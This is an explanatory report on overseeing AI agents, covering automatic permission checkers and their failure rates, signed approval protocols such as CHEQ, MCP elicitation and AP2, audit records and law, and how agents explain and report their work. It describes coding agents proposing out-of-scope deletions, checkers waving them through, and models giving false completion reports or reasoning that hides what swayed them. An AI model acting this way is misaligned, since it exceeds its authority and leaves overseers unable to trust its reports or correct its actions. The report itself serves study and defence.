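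Yang and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in November 2026. They ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches. They deliberately left the scope of the requests ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

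The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The first column of figures below gives the share that each product's checker approved during the tasks. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions without running them, first with the original requests and then with a sentence stating the scope. One such sentence said that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named component.

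| Product | Out-of-scope approved, during tasks | Out-of-scope approved, repeat | Out-of-scope approved, scope stated | Authorised blocked, repeat | Authorised blocked, scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Without the added sentence, the checkers barely separated authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions during the tasks, but also 37% of the authorised ones. Its decisions also varied. In three rounds with the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

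Of the 143 actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so no reviewer could have found those rules by reading more carefully. When Yang and colleagues used stronger models for the checkers, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

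More information about the targets didn't help by itself either. Across ten versions of a common checker, the average miss rate was 58% with the standard inputs and 59% when the checker could also read tool outputs and each target's owner and status. If the request allows the agent to delete anyone's old files, it doesn't matter that a file belongs to a colleague. When the scope was explicit, adding the same information reduced the miss rate from 9% to 1%.

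### Errors that remain when the scope is clear

Some of the remaining errors result from how the companies designed their checkers. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the job's owner may appear only in the output of an earlier search, which the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. With explicit rules but no tool outputs, the common checker still had a miss rate of 60% on such cancellations, compared with 4% when it also had the outputs. Anthropic withholds tool outputs to protect its checker from planted instructions, but this makes it harder for the checker to enforce a rule about ownership.

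Codex's checker reads the outputs but failed in another way, by approving actions it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its written reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

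Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped their checkers. In the original runs, Claude Code left out-of-scope changes behind in 13 of its 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

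A sentence written by an operator may work less well than the one Yang and colleagues used, because they took theirs from the answer key and knew it was complete. They cite another experiment that clarified only which environment a request referred to. Agents in that experiment still acted on the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs that changed anything. Yang and colleagues also tested the version of Claude Code's checker that runs on the user's machine, but the checker has run on a server by default since September, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website.

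### Why the checkers did well in one test and badly in the other

The checkers in the two experiments had to judge different things. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, which a reviewer could judge mostly from their text. Yang and colleagues used ordinary deletions and restarts that would have been correct if the operator had wanted them, but the checker had no record of what the operator wanted. A checker can therefore block 89% of plainly dangerous commands and still approve most actions that break an unstated limit.

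Only people caught six of the commands, but they may add much more to a checker when the danger depends on what the operator wants. The testers had no colleagues whose files they wanted to protect. A real operator might immediately recognise a colleague's name in a list of files, even though the request never mentioned it. Neither experiment measured how much this helps, since Yang and colleagues tested no human reviewers.

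The problem extends beyond these three products. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied whether a request made clear the action, its target and its scope, and found that agents overstepped their limits across the models and products tested.

### What the operator still has to do

The checker's main weakness is that it lacks information, so the operator can help more by giving specific instructions before the work starts than by watching it. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions for at most 3% of requests that named their targets, compared with 34–63% of those that gave a range of tickets. An instruction like "delete these four files" is therefore safer than "delete the old files from last month's tickets".

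When the operator hasn't stated a limit, the agent should ask about it, but auto mode makes this less likely. According to Anthropic's documentation, the setting nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the request or a stored procedure depends on them. This suits an operator who is away, but it works poorly for a vague request because the only remaining safeguard is the checker, which hasn't been given the missing limit either.

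Operators can also keep particular decisions for themselves with ask rules, which prompt them for approval even in auto mode. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed employees of three companies that use Claude Code. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, used auto mode for all his coding but switched back to manual approval when Claude reviewed colleagues' code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he didn't want Claude to communicate with other people for him. At the software company Gusto, a cloud engineer checked each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published the interviews to promote auto mode, so they show where satisfied users still wanted to decide for themselves, but not how often auto mode disappoints people.

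The first two cases fit the consent view of confirmation. A checker can judge whether an email is likely to cause harm, but it can't consent to the email's contents on someone's behalf. The engineer at Gusto was more concerned about how catastrophic a mistake would be. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A careful person who approves such changes one at a time may well do better than the paid testers.

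Blocked actions are also worth reviewing occasionally. Claude Code lists recent ones and lets the operator retry them. Repeated blocks usually mean that the checker lacks information about part of the operator's systems, such as an internal website that it treats as external. In most sessions the only reason displayed is "Blocked by classifier", because the checker now scores severity without writing an explanation. The operator has to work out from the action itself what information was missing.

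### From coding to most Claude apps

Auto mode began as an optional preview for programmers and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached their accounts. According to the December version of *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

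People who don't write code are now more likely to encounter an automatic checker. In September Anthropic began letting ordinary Claude conversations carry out larger tasks, such as preparing a report or spreadsheet. Anthropic says the safety data it published with auto mode apply specifically to Claude Code. Mistakes in programming often stay in a project folder with a full history of changes, but an office worker's agent may share a document or write to a client. These actions rarely look dangerous, and whether they are right often depends on things the operator never mentioned.

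The email in the Lisbon example is one of these, since the operator deleted the sentence that named the hotel. A checker that compared the original draft with the request would probably have approved it, because the message went to the right people and gave the right time. The organisers would then have learned where the operator was staying.

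## Protocols that tie an approval to the action carried out

An approval is useful only if the right person gave it, it covers exactly the action that then runs, and that action runs only once. For example, an operator might review an email to event organisers, delete the sentence about their hotel, and approve the rest. The approval covers only the shorter version. If the software then sends the original draft from a saved copy, the organisers still learn where the operator is staying, even though the log shows a careful review.

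Ordinary software can check whether an action matches what the person approved, without using a language model. Several groups have written protocols (agreed formats and sequences of messages) that let different companies' systems make the same check.

### Pausing an agent and resuming it

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. To propose a purchase, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the package, the price and the card. If the tool requires approval, the framework doesn't run the call yet. It saves the call and the conversation so far, then passes the call to the application the operator uses. The operator may not answer for hours, so the agent can shut down in the meantime.

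*Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API* (Van Johnson, 2026) describes one such framework, in which a reviewer can approve the call, deny it with a reason that the agent can read, or change its arguments first, for example by cutting a refund to $25. The approval then has to cover the new amount instead of the old one, and the agent has to learn about the change, or it may tell the customer to expect the original refund.

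Prices, plans and saved data can change during the pause. The table lists what the software should check before it runs an approved purchase for the Lisbon trip.

| What to check on resuming | What could happen otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| The approver had the authority to decide | A colleague in a shared chat approves a payment on the operator's card |
| The tool and its arguments match the approved ones | The operator approves £846 and the agent pays £940 |
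| The approval hasn't expired | The agent buys the package two days later, after the operator has booked elsewhere |
| The agent hasn't already used the approval | The booking site hangs and the agent pays twice |
| Any conditions still hold | The operator approved a refundable fare that is no longer refundable |
| The operator hasn't changed the decision | The agent buys a package that the operator has since turned down |

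The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, covers several of these checks. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that a server pausing a call protect three things against tampering: the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a hash of the request's important details (a short code computed from those details that changes if they change). These checks don't guarantee that an approval works only once. If the operator's software repeats the same £846 purchase before the expiry time, all three checks still pass. A server that must act only once therefore has to keep its own record of used approvals.

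The approval step can itself be attacked, so a server shouldn't trust an approval just because it arrives in the right format.

### Approvals and rejections that get lost

Software can also fail to follow a person's approval or rejection even without an attacker. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked the resulting orders and accounts, rather than the agents' reports, to see whether approved actions had happened and rejected ones hadn't.

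Deng and colleagues gave three language models 100 retail cases each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action, and together they completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In most of the other seven, the model asked for confirmation again. One of those requests was reasonable, because the model had found a price difference that the customer needed to know about.

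The frameworks were less reliable. CrewAI, which coordinates groups of agents, recorded approvals correctly but failed to restart the steps for 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. All the failures were in workflows with parallel branches or a routing step. After Deng and colleagues repaired the code that schedules those steps, all 672 actions went ahead. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a reviewer approved two order cancellations in one reply, only one ran. Both ran when the reviewer approved them in separate replies.

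Acting on an outdated approval can cost money, whereas losing an approval is usually an inconvenience. In a banking test with a third framework, Agno, a customer approved a transfer on the condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed, but the transfer still went through in all four runs with each model. In another set of runs, the customer withdrew an approved transfer and authorised a different one. The framework carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message. Typing "cancel that" therefore may not cancel an approval that the software has stored separately.

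Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows for n8n, a program that links online services into automatic routines. Four of the 59 they could compare carried out the protected action after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three never checked which button the reviewer had pressed, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the item as "Approved".

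These figures show that developers should test the "Reject" button as well as the "Approve" button, because an operator who has rejected an action has little reason to check whether it happened anyway. They don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, since Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults and ran many of them repeatedly.

### CHEQ

Rosenberg, White and Jennings submitted *CHEQ*, a draft confirmation protocol, in October 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In their example, a traveller discusses at length with an agent whether to fly business class or coach. The traveller wants coach and then says "go ahead and book it", but the agent books business class. A question from the agent might not have prevented this, because the model that misunderstood the traveller would also have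 written the question.

Rosenberg and colleagues therefore require that the confirmation not depend on the language model, and that cryptography provide assurance that the user approved the action. The protocol must also prevent an agent from reusing an old confirmation, and the user must be able to tell that the confirmation happens outside the model. A flight booking works as follows:

1. The user asks for a flight. The model writes a tool call with the flight number and date, and the agent's ordinary software sends it to the airline.
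2. The airline recognises that the request comes from an agent and finds that its policy requires confirmation, for example for flights over $100. It holds the booking and replies with three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one for the pending booking and one for the eventual result.
3. The agent's software keeps the address for the result and passes the others to the user's browser.
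4. The browser opens the confirmation server and gives it the address of the pending booking. The user logs in.
5. The confirmation server fetches a description of the booking, called the CHEQ object, from the airline. It contains the flight, date and price, and the airline has signed it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check, so nobody can alter the object unnoticed.
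6. The user reads the details and accepts or rejects the booking.
7. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the object to the airline. Otherwise it reports the rejection.
8. The agent's software, which has been checking the address for the result, collects it and gives it to the model.

The price on the screen comes from the airline, so an error by the model can't change it. In the example, the traveller would see the business-class fare before paying. But a traveller who clicks without reading would still produce a valid signature for the wrong ticket. Rosenberg and colleagues aim to guarantee that a model's mistakes can't lead to unwanted actions, but a confirmation can guarantee that only if the person reads it.

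CHEQ also depends on the airline recognising an agent, for instance by its access credentials or network address, but an agent that works through the user's own browser may look like the user. The draft treats a login as sufficient and doesn't check that a human is confirming, so the login would have to require something the agent doesn't have, such as the user's fingerprint.

The same arrangement can keep private data from the model. A bank could offer agents a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no account numbers or amounts. When the agent calls it, the user enters those details on the bank's own page, and the agent receives only confirmation that the transfer took place. This would also prevent the model from entering a made-up account number.

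Rosenberg and colleagues submitted the CHEQ draft as individuals, and it expired on 22 April 2026 without a second version. It didn't specify the signature format or the detailed rules for messages, so developers couldn't have built compatible systems from it. A later IETF draft, on requesting evidence of authorisation, mentions a CHEQ-style exchange as one way to obtain a missing approval.

### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

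MCP already lets a tool ask the user questions. The application that runs the agent is the client, and it connects to servers that provide tools, such as a hotel's booking system. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) gives a server two ways to request information during a tool call. In form mode, the client displays a few simple fields, such as a choice of rooms. In URL mode, the user enters the information on a web page, which the client cannot read. Servers must use URL mode for passwords and payment details.

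The client has to show which server is asking and let the user review a form before sending it. The user can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. A server can reasonably ask again after a cancellation, but less reasonably after the user has decided to decline.

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) changed how a server asks the user a question during a call. Previously, the server sent the question to the client as a separate request. Now the server returns a result stating what it needs, and the client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and the server's saved information attached. The server doesn't have to keep anything in memory while it waits, but it must verify the repeated call because the saved information has passed through the client.

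Elicitation is weaker than CHEQ as evidence of approval. The client sends the accepted form to the server without the user's signature, so the server has to trust that a person answered. Forms can also arrive with default values filled in, so an accepted form may contain choices the user never considered. In URL mode, "accept" shows only that the user agreed to open the page, and they may have closed it without paying.

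Elicitation also doesn't ensure that anyone asks the operator before a consequential action. A server can request information, but it can also complete a purchase without asking. The November 2025 specification instructed applications to obtain explicit consent before using any tool, but it also stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" (quoted in Ou, 2026, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*). Whether the operator sees a confirmation therefore depends on the application and the server.

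### Signed mandates for purchases

Sellers and banks have a particular interest in proof of approval because they may have to settle who pays for an agent's mistake. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google said it was transferring ownership to an industry association so that the protocol wouldn't depend on one platform.

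AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, what the agent may pay and with which card. The operator approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model.

Suppose the operator is present when the agent finds the £846 package. Applied to this trip, the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples* starts with the travel site signing the contents of the basket. The trusted surface then shows the operator the package and the payment. The operator approves them with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates, each containing a hash of the signed basket. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider and receives a payment token. It sends the token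 and the checkout mandate to the travel site, which checks the mandate against the basket. The payment processor checks the payment mandate, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

If the operator approves a trip and the agent then moves it by a week, the basket's hash changes and the old mandates no longer match it. The agent has to ask for approval again, even if the price is the same.

If the operator is about to board a plane, they can instead sign "open" mandates, which set limits on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the request. The operator then approves the limits, and the open mandates name a key belonging to the agent. When the agent later finds a package, it signs the final mandates with that key, and the other parties check that the purchase is within the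 limits.

| | Operator present | Operator absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator approves | This package, for £846 | Any purchase within the limits |
| Who authorises the final purchase | The operator, on the trusted surface | The agent, with the key named in the open mandates |
| What the seller checks | The mandate matches the basket | The mandate matches the basket, which meets the limits |
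| Chance to spot the wrong week | When the operator sees the dates | Only if one of the limits rules it out |

The limits can't yet express everything that matters for the trip. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can enforce the £900 ceiling and restrict the sellers, the cards and the payment date, among other things, but not the date of the journey. The *Checkout Mandate* can restrict the sellers and list acceptable items by their identifiers. Version 0.2 of AP2 has no standard limit for "arrives before the opening session" or "refundable". The operator could list particular packages, but only if the agent had found them before the operator left. Without such a list, the mandates would allow anything an approved seller offers for up to £900, including a package for the wrong week.

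Developers can define further limits if they also specify how to test them. Until someone defines one for travel dates, the travel site's best option may be to ask the operator to return. AP2 allows this when a seller can't tell whether a purchase meets the request. The operator then approves the exact basket, as if they had been present from the start.

AP2 also addresses the double payment. If the booking site hangs after taking £846, the agent may not use the open mandates for another purchase until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. For mandates that an agent may use repeatedly, the operator can add a total budget. With a £900 budget, the credential provider would refuse the second £846. The budget is the stronger protection because the receipt rule relies on the agent to follow it.

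A mandate can also protect the operator's bargaining position. The agent gives the payment mandate, which contains the £900 ceiling, to the credential provider. A seller that doesn't process its own payments therefore needn't find out how much the operator was willing to spend.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, also records what a person authorised. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Mastercard, like Google, contributed its scheme to the FIDO Alliance in 2026, and that Visa connected its payment system for agents to ChatGPT. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests so that sellers can tell approved agents from other automated traffic. This mainly identifies the agent. A genuine agent can still buy the wrong package, so the seller also needs evidence of what the operator approved.

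These schemes help only where both sides use them. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, AP2 applies only if both the seller and the agent's platform declare support for it.

### What an audit record can prove

If the operator later disputes the £846 payment, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. A useful record contains the operator's original instruction, the exact action proposed, the details shown on the screen and any edits. It also contains who approved the action, how they proved their identity, when they decided and how long the approval was valid. It includes what the software did afterwards, because without this a record of CrewAI's approvals would have looked correct even though half of the approved actions never happened.

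Several drafts describe how to make approval records hard to alter. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes that a named person sign a hash of one exact action, together with the policy that applied, a validity period and a single-use number. *counter-sign* (2026), another IETF draft, adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before it, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain. In AP2, each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers, so an investigator can match the payment to the approval.

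AP2's specification describes the verified mandates as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. They are good evidence of what the trusted surface had to display, but they can't show that the operator looked at the dates. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and a flawless audit log would have listed all 910 as valid approvals. Recording how long a request was on the screen would help a little. An approval after one second suggests that nobody read the details, but an operator who approves after a minute may have spent that time doing something else.

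Another IETF draft defines a record of the approver's reasons for high-consequence decisions. For a travel booking, having to write "arrives the evening before the opening session" would make the approver look at the arrival date, and it would give an investigator something to compare with the booking. Writing reasons would also take time, and an approver who had to do it often might start pasting in the same sentence, so it makes most sense for rare decisions with serious consequences.

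A record also can't include a limit the operator never stated. If the operator wanted to avoid dawn flights but signed a mandate for any package under £900, and the agent booked a dawn flight within that budget, the record will show that the agent followed its instructions.

### Legal effect

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to confirm each action beforehand. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the system's user acts on it.

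These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that books a conference trip isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 wouldn't require its developer to include a confirmation step. For a system it does cover, an "Approve" button would be weak evidence of compliance if the reviewer couldn't understand what they were approving.

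Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An operator therefore can't get out of a purchase merely by showing that they never approved it, although they may have other grounds, such as that the agent exceeded its authority.

Section 10 lets an individual avoid a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shop's automated checkout, and the checkout gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must notify the shop promptly, return or destroy what they received as reasonably instructed, and not have benefited from it. A final page that shows the dates and asks the buyer to confirm them would normally provide that opportunity. An operator who clicks through such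 a page without reading it may therefore be in a worse position than one who never saw a confirmation.

The rule refers to an error that the individual made, so it also fits poorly when the operator's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent chose the wrong week, the operator may have to rely on the general law of mistake, which section 10 leaves in place, or on the travel site's refund terms.

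## Explanations and reports from the agent

An operator can't dispute a purchase or correct an email before learning that something went wrong, and often the agent is the only source of that information. Agents explain their work at three stages. Reasons given before an action help the operator decide whether to approve it, status messages during the work help them decide whether to step in, and the report afterwards helps them decide whether to accept the result, correct it, or undo what they still can. For example, "This is the cheapest package that arrives in time" is useful before the payment, but as a final report it leaves out whether the agent paid.

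### What an agent should make visible

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should show the person supervising it. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which holds that people in control of a changing situation have to perceive what is happening, understand it, and anticipate what comes next. Their model has a level of information for each of these needs. The last column applies the model to the Lisbon trip.

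| Level | What the agent shows | The trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its current actions, plans and goals | "Comparing packages that arrive by 9 March" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the limits it is working within | "Left out two cheaper packages that land after the opening session" |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and how uncertain they are | "Lands the evening before; a cabin bag might add £60" |

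In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with 30 people who managed simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one, which was sometimes the worse choice. The participants used three displays. The first showed only the first level of information, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projections and uncertainty. Participants correctly followed or rejected the recommendation more often as the display showed more information. Their workload and response times didn't measurably increase, although a study of 30 people could miss a small rise.

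More detail from an agent doesn't always help people judge its suggestions. In another 2016 experiment, Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while an agent suggested changes to its route. Explaining the agent's reasons made people less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding the age of the information behind each suggestion, a detail that was hard to interpret, made them more likely to accept bad suggestions than when they saw only the reasons.

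### Explanations for wrong advice

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The workers got advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that supported the answer. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't improve the final decisions.

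Highlighted words show that an answer has some support, but a wrong answer usually has some too. To judge whether the support is strong enough, the reader still has to do most of the original task.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI system. One kind of explanation was a drawing of the system's proposed route on the maze. A wrong route ran through a wall, and spotting this was much easier than solving a large maze. These drawings made people less likely to accept wrong answers in difficult mazes, but made little difference in easy ones, which people could check without help. Explanations that took more effort to read were less useful, and people relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn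 more by being right.

An operator can check "arrives Tuesday at 17:20; opening session Wednesday at 09:00" much more easily than "chosen for its convenient schedule". But many of an agent's choices can't be checked so directly. For example, a claim that no better travel package exists is hard to check without repeating the search.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people decide which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one version, participants chose before seeing the AI system's suggestion and could then change their choice. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than an ordinary explanation did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people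 who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

Operators can be asked to state one important expectation, such as the latest acceptable arrival time, before they see the package. This is more practical than having them make every decision first, which would leave them little use for an agent.

### Finding mistakes in a trace

A long task produces too many steps to explain one by one. Products usually display a trace, a record of the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes in traces from Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which operators edit a plan before the work starts.

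In the first study, 12 people gave the agent tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways to summarise a trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. They did different tasks with each design, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's steps, which can be sensible even when the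 agent has misread a price.

In the final study, 12 new participants compared the ordinary trace with an improved version that combined the checklist with highlighted evidence and linked each requirement to the matching step. They judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
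| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy with the new interface amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, which came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. With the new one, they were also more confident about the mistakes they missed, which could make them less likely to look again. With so few participants, the increase in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance, and the time saving could be due to chance.

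The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. The interface made the agent's evidence easier to find, but it also presented the agent's mistakes more convincingly.

### Status messages that don't match the screen

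Mercado's participants read displays that researchers had designed to reflect what the simulated agent was doing. A language model often writes its own status messages, and these can be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues watched people use three commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it had done. In a travel task, one agent's activity list contained the entry "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. The entry probably described what the agent had tried to do. An operator who read only the list would have had no reason to doubt the date. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

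Software can prevent some of these errors by reading the page after each action and reporting what it finds. For the travel task, the status message would then have been "Start date: 9 July", whatever the agent had meant to click.

### Reports of work that didn't happen

The final report is even further removed from the actions it describes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans and final reports with automatic logs of their tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. They measured how much each report left out:

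omission = 1 − (actions that some claim in the report refers to) / (all actions)

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the actions in a session. This is mostly because the reports were short, and most operators wouldn't want a report on every action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, each of which could count for only one action. A report of that length would leave out at least 93% of the actions, however well the agent chose what to mention.

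It matters more whether the few claims in these reports are true. About a third of them concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug. One agent ended its report with "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and hadn't run any tests. Another reported creating a pull request after only inspecting existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that simple text matching couldn't link to the log, and found support for 36. They chose these claims partly based on another model's judgments, so the result doesn't show how often reports are wrong in general.

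They also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. Let C(R, X) be the share of the steps in report R that also appear, in the same order, in another record X. With P for the plan and L for the log, the drift is:

drift = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

An agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run a command, but stop after the edit. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two thirds matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The median drift across all sessions was zero, but drift tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55).

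This would be a serious problem for operators who approve a plan and later read only the report, because the report would be most reassuring when the agent had done something else. The measure is crude, though, because it sorts all actions into six types, so running a test and searching a test file both count as executing a command. A log with few types of action would also match any plan or report poorly, which could account for part of the correlation.

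Developers also could not infer trouble from how much a report left out. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

Some false reports are more serious than a missing test run. OpenAI describes a session in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had only inserted the expected answer.

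### How common false reports are

Newer models make fewer false claims about their work. When OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misrepresented what it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the training tasks used to compare models, final reports clearly contradicted the work in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's attempts and 0.59% of those by the older Opus 4.6. A classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so these figures exclude subtler omissions.

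The rates are far higher in tests designed to provoke false reports. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic collected coding sessions with obvious problems, such as failing tests, that the original model had summarised misleadingly. It then asked other models to summarise the same work, sometimes adding praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 omitted them far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's summary of the card, gives the rate as 4.6% for Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

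An operator's own risk of getting a false report depends on the task. When the work goes well, an honest report is also a flattering one, so false reports will make up a small share of all sessions. The share of failures that the agent admits matters more, and the test with failing sessions comes closer to measuring it.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

A report can list every action correctly and still give the wrong reason for one of them. For example, an agent might say it chose a hotel because the hotel is near the venue, when a sentence planted on the hotel's website decided the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it includes the factors that led to the model's answer.

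One way to test whether a model explains its answers faithfully is to slip a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, its explanation should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied this test to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

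OpenAI runs a related test, in which a second model reads only the first model's written reasoning and tries to infer what that model did or what influenced it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was about as revealing as GPT-5.5's, but the results varied by subject. Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to acknowledge that a user's suggested answer to a moral question had influenced it, but more likely to connect a patient's proposed diagnosis to its own conclusion. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that explains itself well on one kind of task will do so on another.

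Reading an agent's reasoning wouldn't always expose a false report. In some of OpenAI's tests, Sol's tools had stopped working. Its reasoning mentioned the failure and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, but the final answer could still present unverified work as complete.

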